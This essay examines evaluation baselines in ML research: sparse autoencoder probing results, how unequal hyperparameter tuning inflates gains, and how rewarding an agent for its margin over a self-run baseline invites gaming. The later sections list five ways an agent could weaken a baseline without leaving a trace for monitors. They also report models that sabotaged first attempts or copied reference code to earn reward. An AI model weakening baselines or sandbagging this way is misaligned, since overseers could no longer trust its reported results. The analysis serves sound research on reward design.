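*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression (a form of linear probe), trained on the raw activations with ten hyperparameter settings each.

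For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus autoencoder probes. If autoencoders help, the second choice should do better on the test data.

Including the autoencoder probe slightly lowered overall test performance, even though it had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help more when training data were scarce or one class was rare, but found no meaningful improvement in either case. When training data contained wrong labels, an autoencoder probe did no better than logistic regression.

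Autoencoder probes also tended to generalise worse when the test data changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 when the text was in English, but 0.64 when it was in French.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token, and they did the same with the raw activations in the baseline. This version of the baseline works poorly because a single raw activation has no particular meaning, so its highest value is not very informative.

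Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 tasks. Autoencoder probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time, and probes that used the whole text beat them 19.6% of the time. When the researchers let the baseline use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to weight most, the autoencoders' win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from limiting the baseline to one token.

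In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, but several promising results disappeared when they looked harder for a baseline. Autoencoders once seemed to be ahead on very noisy data, but only because Kantamneni and Engels had compared the methods' best test scores. When they used validation scores instead, they could not tell in advance which method would do better.

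Autoencoders kept some advantages. In a well-known grammar dataset, a single latent flagged mislabelled sentences. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences, but the latent classified them considerably more accurately. Kantamneni and Engels also found it easier to spot dataset flaws with autoencoders, because the software and the latents' labels already existed.

One reader of their post objected that even a perfect autoencoder might lose this test, because all the probes read the same layer and the model may represent some concepts more clearly at another. The reader added that a task may depend on hundreds of simple concepts, which a probe limited to a few latents can't combine. Engels and Kantamneni acknowledge a similar possibility in their paper, and add that the autoencoder probes might have won with more work.

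A 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, agrees that the baseline affects which method appears to win, but warns against blaming it for every disagreement. Another study found that autoencoders beat last-token probes, but it also used different tasks and built its classifiers differently, so the baseline, the tasks or the classifiers could explain the disagreement.

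### DeepMind's search for a useful task

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. Several of them had helped to build the autoencoders used in both studies above. They trained probes to recognise requests with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected that a probe with only a few latents would not pick up accidental patterns and so would work better on the new data.

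A linear probe scored 1.0 on the validation data and 0.999 on the changed data. Probes that used a single autoencoder latent did much worse. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap.

The autoencoders also seem to lose relevant information. A linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations had an AUROC 0.048 lower on the changed data than a probe trained on the activations themselves.

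The baseline scored 0.999, so the task could not have shown an advantage for autoencoders, or any other method, even if there was one. Smith and colleagues would have been content with a score close to the baseline's.

The autoencoders did help clean the data. A latent for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. Fixing this also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison somewhat understates the autoencoders' contribution.

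The team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders because of several results, including AxBench, the probing study and a failed attempt by others to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In one success elsewhere, autoencoders stopped a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce, but the team considered that a niche case.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with the team's reading of the probing result. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not give a better classifier, because nothing guarantees that classifiers using fewer concepts work better on new data. Marks preferred a test where a person reads the latents' labels and removes the latents that look irrelevant. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent,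 so it counts against autoencoders if they can't do it and linear probes can.

A recent physics example supports part of each view. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the test for that task. The probe was always likely to outperform a single latent because it learned from labels and could combine all 256 activations.

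### Random models and random autoencoders

It is odd that autoencoders had looked so good if simple methods do so well. A common measure of autoencoder quality is the auto-interpretability score. A language model describes a latent from passages where it is active, and a language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. Accurate predictions give a high score.

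In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the automated interpretability scores were close to those for the trained models.

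The measure does carry some information, because scores fell to about chance when the trained model was given fresh noise at every token instead of its usual input. A random network probably still passes on patterns already in the text. For example, a latent that responds to one particular word is easy to describe, and a network needs no training to produce it.

Another measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, they still activated on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders find anything in trained models, but not that they find nothing.

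In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In their mildest baseline, the directions started at random and had to stay fairly close to their starting values. Stricter baselines froze the directions completely, or froze the part that determines when a latent is active. The best results from these baselines were nearly as good as those of normal autoencoders.

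| Measure | Random baseline | Normal autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The mildest baseline was only loosely random. Its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves room to learn a good deal. With completely frozen directions, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. The probing score barely fell, since one of tens of thousands of latents is likely to match a concept by luck.

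Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%, and nearly all of them in a simpler version of the test.

It is less clear whether newer autoencoder designs do better on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues found one of the newest designs, the Matryoshka autoencoder, encouraging because it reduces some known faults in the latents.

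### Finding concepts nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they apply to tasks such as steering and probing, where the researcher names a concept in advance, and not to discovering new concepts. For example, a researcher might look for whatever is biasing a model's output, or for an unexpected predictor of disease, without having any labels to train a probe on.

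This seems right, and the question-mark latent is a small example, but discovery needs a baseline too. Marks mentions an exercise in which researchers had to uncover a hidden problem in a model. Autoencoders had looked impressive there until semantic search, which looks up training documents by their meaning, also turned out to work well. Semantic search requires access to the training data but no interpretability.

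In another case, researchers wanted to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's occupations from their biographies. SHIFT, a method in which a person picks out the latents related to gender and removes them, worked well, but so did deleting the gendered words from the text. Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, took this as a sign that the task was easier than expected. SHIFT might still be useful where nobody can isolate the unwanted concept by editing or labelling data, but another researcher doubted that this happens often.

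### Why the comparison came late

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers could not check an autoencoder's latents against the right answer. They measured things that were easier to compute, mainly how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations and how few latents it needed. The natural comparison was with another autoencoder, because a prompt does not reconstruct activations and could not be scored this way. For example, in 2024 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that their design improved on the prevailing ways of training autoencoders.

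A few papers included controls or practical tests. A 2023 Anthropic paper compared trained and random models and found that auto-interpretability scores differed between the two, but the models had only one layer. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the few papers that reported practical benefits each studied one example in detail, and their baselines varied in quality.

These comparisons left out the stronger alternative, prompting, and tuning the older autoencoders more carefully would not have fixed that. The baselines they did include were not badly tuned, unlike many in recommender research.

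### The reward an agent could have earned

If a research agent had worked on steering before AxBench came out, and its reward had been its margin over an autoencoder, then on the benchmark's figures it would have received 0.239 − 0.165 = 0.074 for proposing difference in means and 0.378 for proposing ReFT-r1. With prompting as the baseline, the rewards would have been −0.655 and −0.351.

A constant baseline like this would not have affected GRPO training. But both methods would have counted as progress in a search that keeps every idea that beats the baseline, or under a reward for beating it. An agent rewarded for the raw steering score and free to use any method would have had good reason to try prompting.

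Similarly, in work on detecting harmful requests, an agent that retrained an autoencoder on conversations would have earned a reward for closing half the gap to a linear probe. The probe was already available, needed less compute and was almost perfect.

Judging every method against a prompt can also undervalue useful methods. ReFT-r1 was much better than the other steering methods in the benchmark, which may be valuable to someone who needs to control a model where prompts fail. It would still count as a failure under a reward for beating the prompt. The designer has to decide what the method is for before choosing the baseline, and then measure how well it serves that purpose. If the purpose is to resist jailbreaks, the test should subject both the prompt and the steering method to jailbreaks.

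## How does unequal tuning produce a gain?

A paper usually reports a method's best score across several hyperparameter settings, and that score tends to be higher when more settings are tried. Researchers who try fifty settings for their own method and five for the baseline will therefore usually find a gain, even if the two methods are equally good.

### The best of five and the best of fifty

Suppose someone picks settings at random for two methods. For both methods, each trial's score is drawn from the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2 points.

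The best of n draws is at most v only if every draw is at most v, so

P(best ≤ v) = P(one draw ≤ v)ⁿ.

A single draw has a 97.7% chance of staying below 84. Five draws all stay below it 89% of the time, but fifty draws do so only 32%. Applying the same formula to every value of v gives the expected best score.

| Trials | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 |
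| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0 |

If the new method gets 50 trials and an equally good baseline gets 5, the new method leads by about 2.2 points on average. It comes out ahead 91% of the time, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to the new method.

The first few extra baseline trials reduce the lead most. Raising the baseline's budget from 5 trials to 20 would cut the expected lead to less than 0.8 points. The lead also depends on how much scores vary with the settings. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points instead of 2, the expected lead over a 5-trial baseline would be only 0.2 points.

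Real scores are rarely normally distributed, because some settings fail completely and most measures have a maximum possible value. The exact figures are therefore only illustrative, but extra random trials raise the expected best score whenever scores vary.

### Why significance tests don't remove the gap

Testing on separate data removes only the part of the lead that came from luck. The 2 points of spread in the example are real differences between settings, and a better learning rate is still better on new examples, so most of the lead remains. If each validation score also contained random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the new method would lead by about 2.4 points on the validation data and 1.9 on fresh data.

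Rerunning with new random seeds doesn't help either. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, and someone reruns each method's chosen setting with ten seeds. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.22, so a lead of 2.2 points is nearly ten standard errors and passes a significance test.

That result is correct about which of the two chosen settings is better, but it doesn't establish that either method is better.

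### Plotting the score against the budget

Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report expected validation performance, which is the expected best validation score after n random trials, for every n up to the number they ran. It requires no extra experiments, because the trials from an ordinary random search are enough to estimate it:

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ).

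The sum runs over the scores v that the search produced. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The part in brackets is the chance that the best of n trials scores exactly v.

For example, if four trials scored 70, 72, 74 and 76, and two of these scores are drawn at random with replacement, the chances that the higher one is 70, 72, 74 or 76 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, respectively. The expected best of two is therefore 74.25, compared with 73 for a single trial.

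Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate tends to be slightly low, and they derived an unbiased alternative. The estimate tends to be low partly because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging over all pairs of different trials in the example gives 74.67.

The curves for two methods can cross. Take the method above, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2, and another with a mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 4. After 5 trials each, the first leads by 0.7 points. After 50 trials each, the second leads by 1.5, because its best settings are better but harder to find.

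Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random tuning trials for each of two programs that rate the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, and a convolutional neural network had the higher expected accuracy with more. Their best accuracies were close, at 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

They also retested a published finding about ELMo, an older language model whose word representations serve as input to other models. The original researchers had found that leaving ELMo's weights fixed worked better than training them further for each task. In the rerun, this was true with roughly 6 to 24 hours of computing. With ten days, further training worked better, and with less than two hours, it was better not to use ELMo at all.

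The curves can also suggest how much tuning a published score needed. For a paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another, it took about 2 random trials to match the simplest baseline's published score and about 20 to match the new model's. These are not the budgets the original researchers used, since they probably tuned by hand and Dodge and colleagues had to guess the search ranges. But more trials improved every model well beyond its published score, so the original comparison had not shown what the baselines could do.

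Readers usually can't make this check from the paper alone. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

### Opposite conclusions from different search ranges

Even with the same number of trials, the range researchers search can determine which method wins. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues compared optimizers on an image-recognition task. Adam, on which AdamW is based, did worse than two simpler optimizers. These were stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and momentum (also called heavy ball), which adds part of the previous step to each new one.

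Wilson and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate but left another hyperparameter, ε, at its default. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, plus ε. The usual value of ε is 10⁻⁸, just enough to prevent division by zero. If ε is very large, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and, with a suitably higher learning rate, behaves like momentum. So with enough tuning, Adam should never do worse than momentum.

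In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) reran the comparison with the original code. Adam again did worse when they tuned only the learning rate, but once they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, the optimizers reached nearly identical error rates. The default ε was a serious handicap in other tasks too, because the best values in four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude.

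In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this problem hyperparameter deception, even though the researcher may be acting in good faith. They reversed Wilson and colleagues' conclusion by changing the range of hyperparameters searched for Adam, and noted that the original result was overturned despite being statistically significant.

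In their second example, an even smaller change to the search changed which optimizer won. They trained a language model with heavy ball and with Nesterov momentum, a close variant, and ran each combination of optimizer and search ten times. Nesterov momentum won when they tried learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but heavy ball won when they tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40 from that list.

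### A defence against hyperparameter deception

Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can choose the search ranges and random seeds and delete the records of unwelcome runs, but has only a limited computing time t. A way of drawing conclusions is safe from the demon if, for every claim p,

¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p).

Here B p means that the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ means that the demon can reliably bring something about within an expected time t. The formula rules out methods of inference that the demon could steer to either p or its opposite.

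Their defence uses random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it on its own. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe if

R ≥ √(t e^(γK) / K),

where γ limits how much the permitted searches can differ. No setting may be more than e^γ times as likely to come up in one permitted search as in another.

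The number of trials the researcher needs depends heavily on γ. Suppose the demon can run 1,000 trials and each group has 10. If γ is 0.1, so that permitted searches are nearly the same, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. If γ is 1, the researcher needs about 1,500 groups, or 15,000 trials, far more than the demon can run.

The theorem also doesn't cover the choice between fixing ε and varying it, because no finite γ describes the difference between those searches. Researchers would first have to agree to vary ε, and the dispute over Adam was largely about whether to do so.

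Even when the conditions hold, the conclusion may be false, because the defence guarantees only that the demon can't obtain contradictory conclusions within time t. If every permitted range leaves out a method's best settings, all the groups may agree on the wrong winner.

Cooper and colleagues ran 200 trials per optimizer to test a looser version that requires a large majority instead of unanimity. In 79% of their resampled comparisons, stochastic gradient descent did not beat Adam. That was enough to reach a conclusion if they required 75% agreement, but not 80%.

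This test is weaker evidence about Adam than it looks. The range for ε had first been moved up until Adam's results began to get worse, and the final range was 10¹⁰ to 10¹². With ε that large, Adam is practically the same as heavy ball, so a near tie was to be expected.

Wilson and colleagues could have avoided much of the trouble by claiming only that Adam with the default ε did worse on their task, for which they had good evidence. Choi and colleagues suggest treating Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimizers, which would make the two sets of results consistent.

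### Inequalities that the number of trials doesn't reveal

Researchers often run the baseline inside the code they wrote for the new method, so it inherits settings they chose for that method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method but that nobody has checked for the baseline. In physics simulation, *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) reports that comparing a carefully tuned model with one run on largely shared settings can change the apparent gap by orders of magnitude.

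Inherited settings can lower a method's score even when they come from another version of the same method. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the Muon optimizer, written for different software libraries. The PyTorch version scored 0.31 with settings tuned for the other version and 0.42 with settings tuned for itself. Making the PyTorch code faster while keeping the inherited settings had raised its score by only 0.02.

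The choice of search range can also hide tuning effort. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW over a narrow range and over a broad range that contained it, and simulated 20 trials for each. The narrow range did better on all eight tasks. On one image-recognition model, the error rate was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one.

With unlimited trials, the broad range could not have done worse, but with only 20, many were wasted on poor settings. Someone who has worked with a method for months knows which settings to try, an advantage that the trial count doesn't reflect. If researchers then centre the baseline's range on the new method's best values, they may give the baseline the same number of trials but a much worse range to search.

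A comparison can also be unfair when researchers tune the two methods for different goals. Dahl and colleagues trained the same image model twice with AdamW, once for 233,333 steps and once for 186,666, with a learning rate that fell to its lowest value at the end of each run. The final error rates were almost the same, so the shorter run was 1.25 times as fast. If the longer run had been a published baseline, tuned for accuracy with a generous number of steps, researchers could have claimed that speed-up for a new optimizer that was no better than AdamW.

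Engineering work is another form of tuning. *From 80x to 385x* (2026) describes a faster program for finding which of many stored patterns is closest to an input. Its developer made the new program 5.6 to 10.1 times as fast as its earlier version, then applied every relevant improvement to the baseline, which became 2 to 3 times as fast. The new program was still faster than the baseline, but improving only the new program would have overstated its advantage by a factor of 2 to 3. Improving the baseline took about a third of the effort already going into the project.

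In reinforcement learning, small choices in the code can have a similar effect. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Engstrom and colleagues found that such choices accounted for a substantial part of some algorithms' apparent gains.

Inventing a method also involves trials. Dahl and colleagues point out that someone who tries 1,000 methods on a few tasks, and finds one that works "without much tuning", may have hidden the tuning. They don't object to this if the method also works on new tasks. But if the comparison uses the same few tasks, the new method was chosen from 1,000 for how well it suits them, while the baseline may have been tried only once.

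A recent result shows how easily good tuning can be mistaken for a better method. AdEMAMix is a variant of AdamW that adds a long-term memory of past gradients. One version came second of 13 entries in Kasimbeg and colleagues' test, with a score of 0.52. But it was set to phase in the memory over 500,000 steps, and no training run was expected to last much beyond 113,000. The memory therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the memory scored 0.25 and came twelfth.

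### What an equal budget means

Giving both methods the same number of trials removes the advantage in the first example, where their scores had the same distribution. But real methods differ in how many hyperparameters they have and in how much a poor setting lowers their scores. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 random settings for each of four optimizers on nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time allowed for the task by the time needed to reach a target, so higher is better. If a run stopped before reaching the target, they estimated the time needed. They counted a setting as failed if its average score was 0.2 or less.

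| Optimizer | Hyperparameters tuned | Settings that failed | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo had the best expected score with up to five trials, because almost any of its settings worked reasonably well. With more trials, Muon and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, overtook it. NAdamW was slightly better than Muon when all tasks had to share one setting, but Muon was clearly better when each task could have its own.

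The number of hyperparameters explains only part of this, since NAdamW had the fewest and still failed far more often than DiLoCo. The failure rates also depend on the ranges, because a wider range usually includes more bad settings.

Trials can also differ in how long they take. In Dodge and colleagues' sentiment test, a trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics processor. With equal computing time, logistic regression would have had 25 times as many trials. Whether equal time is fairer than equal trials depends on whether the eventual user is short of computing time or of something else, such as the patience to set up more runs.

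Using the same search ranges for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the best values can differ, as with Lion and AdamW, and hyperparameters with the same name can even have different units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving each algorithm "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which is sensible but leaves the researcher to judge what is comparable.

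An equal-budget comparison therefore supports a claim only about the two methods with the search ranges, budget and tuning goal that were used. If the curves cross, a result at one budget is weak evidence about which method is better at another. A designer who rewards an agent for beating a baseline has to choose a budget for the comparison, and the best choice is probably close to the budget that the method's users will have.

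Dodge and colleagues note that if a method wins with a smaller tuning budget than the baseline, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion. If it wins with a larger budget, the gain could come from the method, the budget or both.

A cautious designer could therefore give the baseline more trials than the new method, but would then reject some real improvements. In the first example, a new method that was 1 point better at every setting would appear about 1.2 points worse if it got 5 trials and the baseline got 50.

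## What does the reward teach when the agent runs both sides of the comparison?

A cautious designer can give the baseline extra trials, but an agent that runs both methods and is rewarded for the margin between them has a reason to give it fewer. Lowering the baseline's score by a point raises the reward as much as improving the method's score by a point, and it usually takes less effort because the agent can often do it by leaving work undone.

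### Splitting a hundred trials

Suppose an agent has 100 trials to divide between its new method and the baseline. The two methods are equally good, with the same spread of scores as before (a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2 points). If the agent spends n trials on its own method, the expected margin is

E[best of n] − E[best of 100 − n].

The formula for the expected best score then gives these margins.

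| Trials for the method | Trials for the baseline | Margin in standard deviations | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| 95 | 5 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.50 | 5.0 |

Every trial that the agent moves from the baseline to its own method raises the expected margin, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by leaving the baseline almost untuned. With 50 trials each, the method and the baseline both have an expected best score of 84.5. With 99 trials for the method and 1 for the baseline, the expected best scores are 85.0 and 80.0. Undertuning the baseline accounts for 4.5 points of that 5-point margin.

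The incentive also gets stronger as the baseline gets weaker. Moving one trial from the baseline to the agent's method adds only about 0.03 points to the margin when the trials are evenly split, but about 1.1 points when the baseline has two trials left.

An agent that has already run 50 trials of its method would need about 1,000 to raise the method's expected best score by 2 points. Running 6 baseline trials instead of 50 lowers the baseline's expected best score by the same amount and saves computing time.

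An agent that splits its trials evenly would need a method 5 points better than the baseline at every setting to earn what an agent with the 99-to-1 split gets for no improvement. With the 99-to-1 split, even a method 2 points worse than the baseline would earn about 3 points.

The model overstates the reward from the 99-to-1 split, because an agent that runs a baseline only once will probably use its published default settings, which are usually better than randomly drawn ones. If the default is as good as the best of five random trials, the split earns about 2.7 points instead of 5.

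An agent rewarded for its method's raw score would also have no reason to tune the baseline. But the uneven split of tuning would add only half a point to its reward, and the reward would still measure how good the method is.

Two paper mills in Maine exploited a similar incentive. The operator of New England's power grid paid large customers for drawing less electricity than their baseline, which it first set from their average use over five working days. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), a mill in Lincoln turned down its own generator during those five days and bought about $10,000 of extra power from the grid. It then returned to normal operation and was paid for the apparent saving. Days on which the operator accepted an offer to save power did not count towards later baselines, so the mill kept its baseline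 high by offering at the lowest permitted price almost every working day. It received $379,016 in about six months. The commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the same scheme at a larger mill in Rumford, which expected to recover its $120,000 cost within a week and received $2.84 million. Both mills admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

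### How the weak baseline gets into the agent's habits

A constant baseline cancels out in GRPO, but a baseline that the agent runs can score differently in each attempt. In this hypothetical group, the agent tuned the baseline in two attempts and left it at its defaults in the other two.

| Method's score | Baseline's score | Margin | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 73.5 (tuned) | 0.5 | +0.59 |
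| 72 | 70 (default) | 2.0 | +1.29 |
| 70 | 73.5 (tuned) | −3.5 | −1.29 |
| 68 | 70 (default) | −2.0 | −0.59 |

The algorithm gives more reinforcement to the attempt that scored 72 than to the one that scored 74, and more discouragement to the attempt that scored 70 than to the one that scored 68. The attempts with a tuned baseline had better methods on average, but training would still make the agent less likely to tune baselines.

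This can only happen if attempts vary, because if an agent always tuned its baselines equally well, the algorithm would have no neglectful attempts to reinforce. Some variation is likely, if only because some attempts run short of time. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested three leading agents, identifies experimental rigour as their main weakness.

### Five ways to weaken a baseline

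The table lists five routes to a weak baseline, roughly from the hardest to notice to the easiest.

| Route | What a reader would find | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an old comparator | A baseline that other papers also use | The agent copied the choice from those papers |
| Leaving the default settings | The settings from the official code | The agent took them as the inventors' recommendation |
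| Cutting the training time | A smaller number of steps in a settings file | The agent was running out of time |
| Omitting the strongest rival | A missing row in the results, or an unreported run in the logs | The agent did not know about the rival |
| Breaking the baseline's code | A fault in the program | An ordinary bug |

Human researchers use several of these routes too. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) lists selective tuning and the choice of baselines among the design decisions that affect results.

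The catalogue *questionable practices ml* calls tuning baselines less than one's own method "baseline nerfing" and classes it as plausibly accidental. It calls choosing weak baselines "baseline hacking" and classes it as deliberate. "Deliberate" fits a person who looks at the results and then picks the comparison that flatters the new method. But with a trained agent, the selection can happen in the training algorithm. The agent may choose a baseline before it knows any scores, and the algorithm then reinforces the choices that happened to give large margins.

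The first three routes therefore require no intent to deceive. An agent might write in its reasoning that it will run the baseline with its standard settings, which is true and sounds like normal practice. If attempts containing that sentence tend to get more reward, training makes the sentence more common. The agent never has to work out that a weak baseline raises its reward, and skipping a search leaves no trace in its reasoning for a monitor to find.

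Experiments on other rewards support this. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test that planted a fake reward for using the word "absolutely". Models that wrote out their reasoning exploited it sooner, but models without written reasoning also reached nearly the maximum within 100 training steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase how often models use shortcuts without proportionally increasing how often they mention those shortcuts in their reasoning.

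The last two routes are more likely to leave evidence. If an agent runs a strong rival and then leaves it out of the comparison, the run is still in its logs. If it damages the baseline's code, the damaging line is in the code. But neither proves intent, since ordinary bugs also weakened the supervised fine-tuning baselines for LUFFY and ReLIFT.

### Would training find these routes?

No published experiment seems to have trained a research agent on its margin over a baseline that the agent itself ran. The closest training runs used other rewards. *Continually self-improving AI* rewarded raw scores. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) rewarded gains, but a separate language model with fixed weights predicted those gains from records of real experiments, so the agent did not run a baseline that it could neglect.

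The closest test of rewarding a margin that the model controls comes from a different task, writing code that reproduces a picture of a chart. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make one attempt, see the result, and then try again. The paper compared several rewards, including one that added a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second attempt scored higher than the first. The scores below are out of 100.

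| What the reward included | First attempt | Second attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second attempt's score | 81.8 | 83.9 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus the bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 17.6 |
| The same, plus the bonus and half the first attempt's score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 0.5 |

The bonus widened the gap between the two attempts by 15.5 points, of which 15.1 came from a worse first attempt and 0.4 from a better second one. First attempts scored lower partly because the share whose code ran dropped from 91.8% to 64.5%. Even among charts that rendered both times, the second attempt scored about 10 points higher than the first, so the model was also producing worse first charts.

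Tang and colleagues say the model intentionally produced extremely poor first attempts, but scores alone can't establish intent. Training would have reinforced poor first attempts whether or not the model had planned them.

When the first attempt was also rewarded, the model stopped sabotaging it, but it also nearly stopped improving its charts, and it repeated its first program in 55.6% of cases. A little sabotage should still have increased the total reward, because making the first attempt 2 points worse would have lost about 0.01 in reward and could have gained the 0.1 bonus. Training therefore does not find every way to increase the reward, at least not in a run of this length.

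The same repair would not work for a full margin reward. If the agent also earned w times the baseline's score, its reward would be

S(method) − (1 − w) × S(baseline),

so a weaker baseline would still pay for any w below 1. At w = 1 the baseline drops out and the agent is earning the raw score.

In the chart task, the first attempt was the model's own draft, which it could ruin in a few lines, whereas a research agent would have to produce a whole experiment with a believable result. Neglecting a baseline takes less effort than ruining a draft, though.

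An earlier method used a bonus closer to the margin. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds α times the gain in score from the first attempt to the second, where α is ideally above 1. The bonus was meant to keep the model from settling on one answer and never correcting it. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the total reward is both scores plus the bonus, two right answers earn 2 and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. With α above 1, the model would earn more by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it, if training credits the first attempt with the bonus.

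Other designers have taken precautions against a baseline that moves with the model. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter et al., 2025) rewarded a model for writing a thought that helped it predict the next token of a text. The baseline was the prediction of a copy of the model that did not see the thought. At each step, the copy moved only 0.1% of the way towards the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues made it lag partly "to mitigate reward hacking".

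A first attempt can also get worse without any reward for making it worse. In *Progress-SQL* (2026), a model learned to write database queries and could correct them after feedback. When late corrections earned as much as early ones, the model came to rely on longer chains of corrections, and it did much worse in tests that allowed only one attempt.

Agents probably learn a shortcut faster when honest success is harder. *Kevin* (2025) describes small models that were trained to write GPU kernels and learned to copy the reference program they were supposed to replace. They rarely wrote a correct kernel, so the copies were probably the only attempts with a positive reward, and the algorithm reinforced them disproportionately. A research agent could easily be in the same position, because many new methods give little or no gain over a well-tuned baseline.

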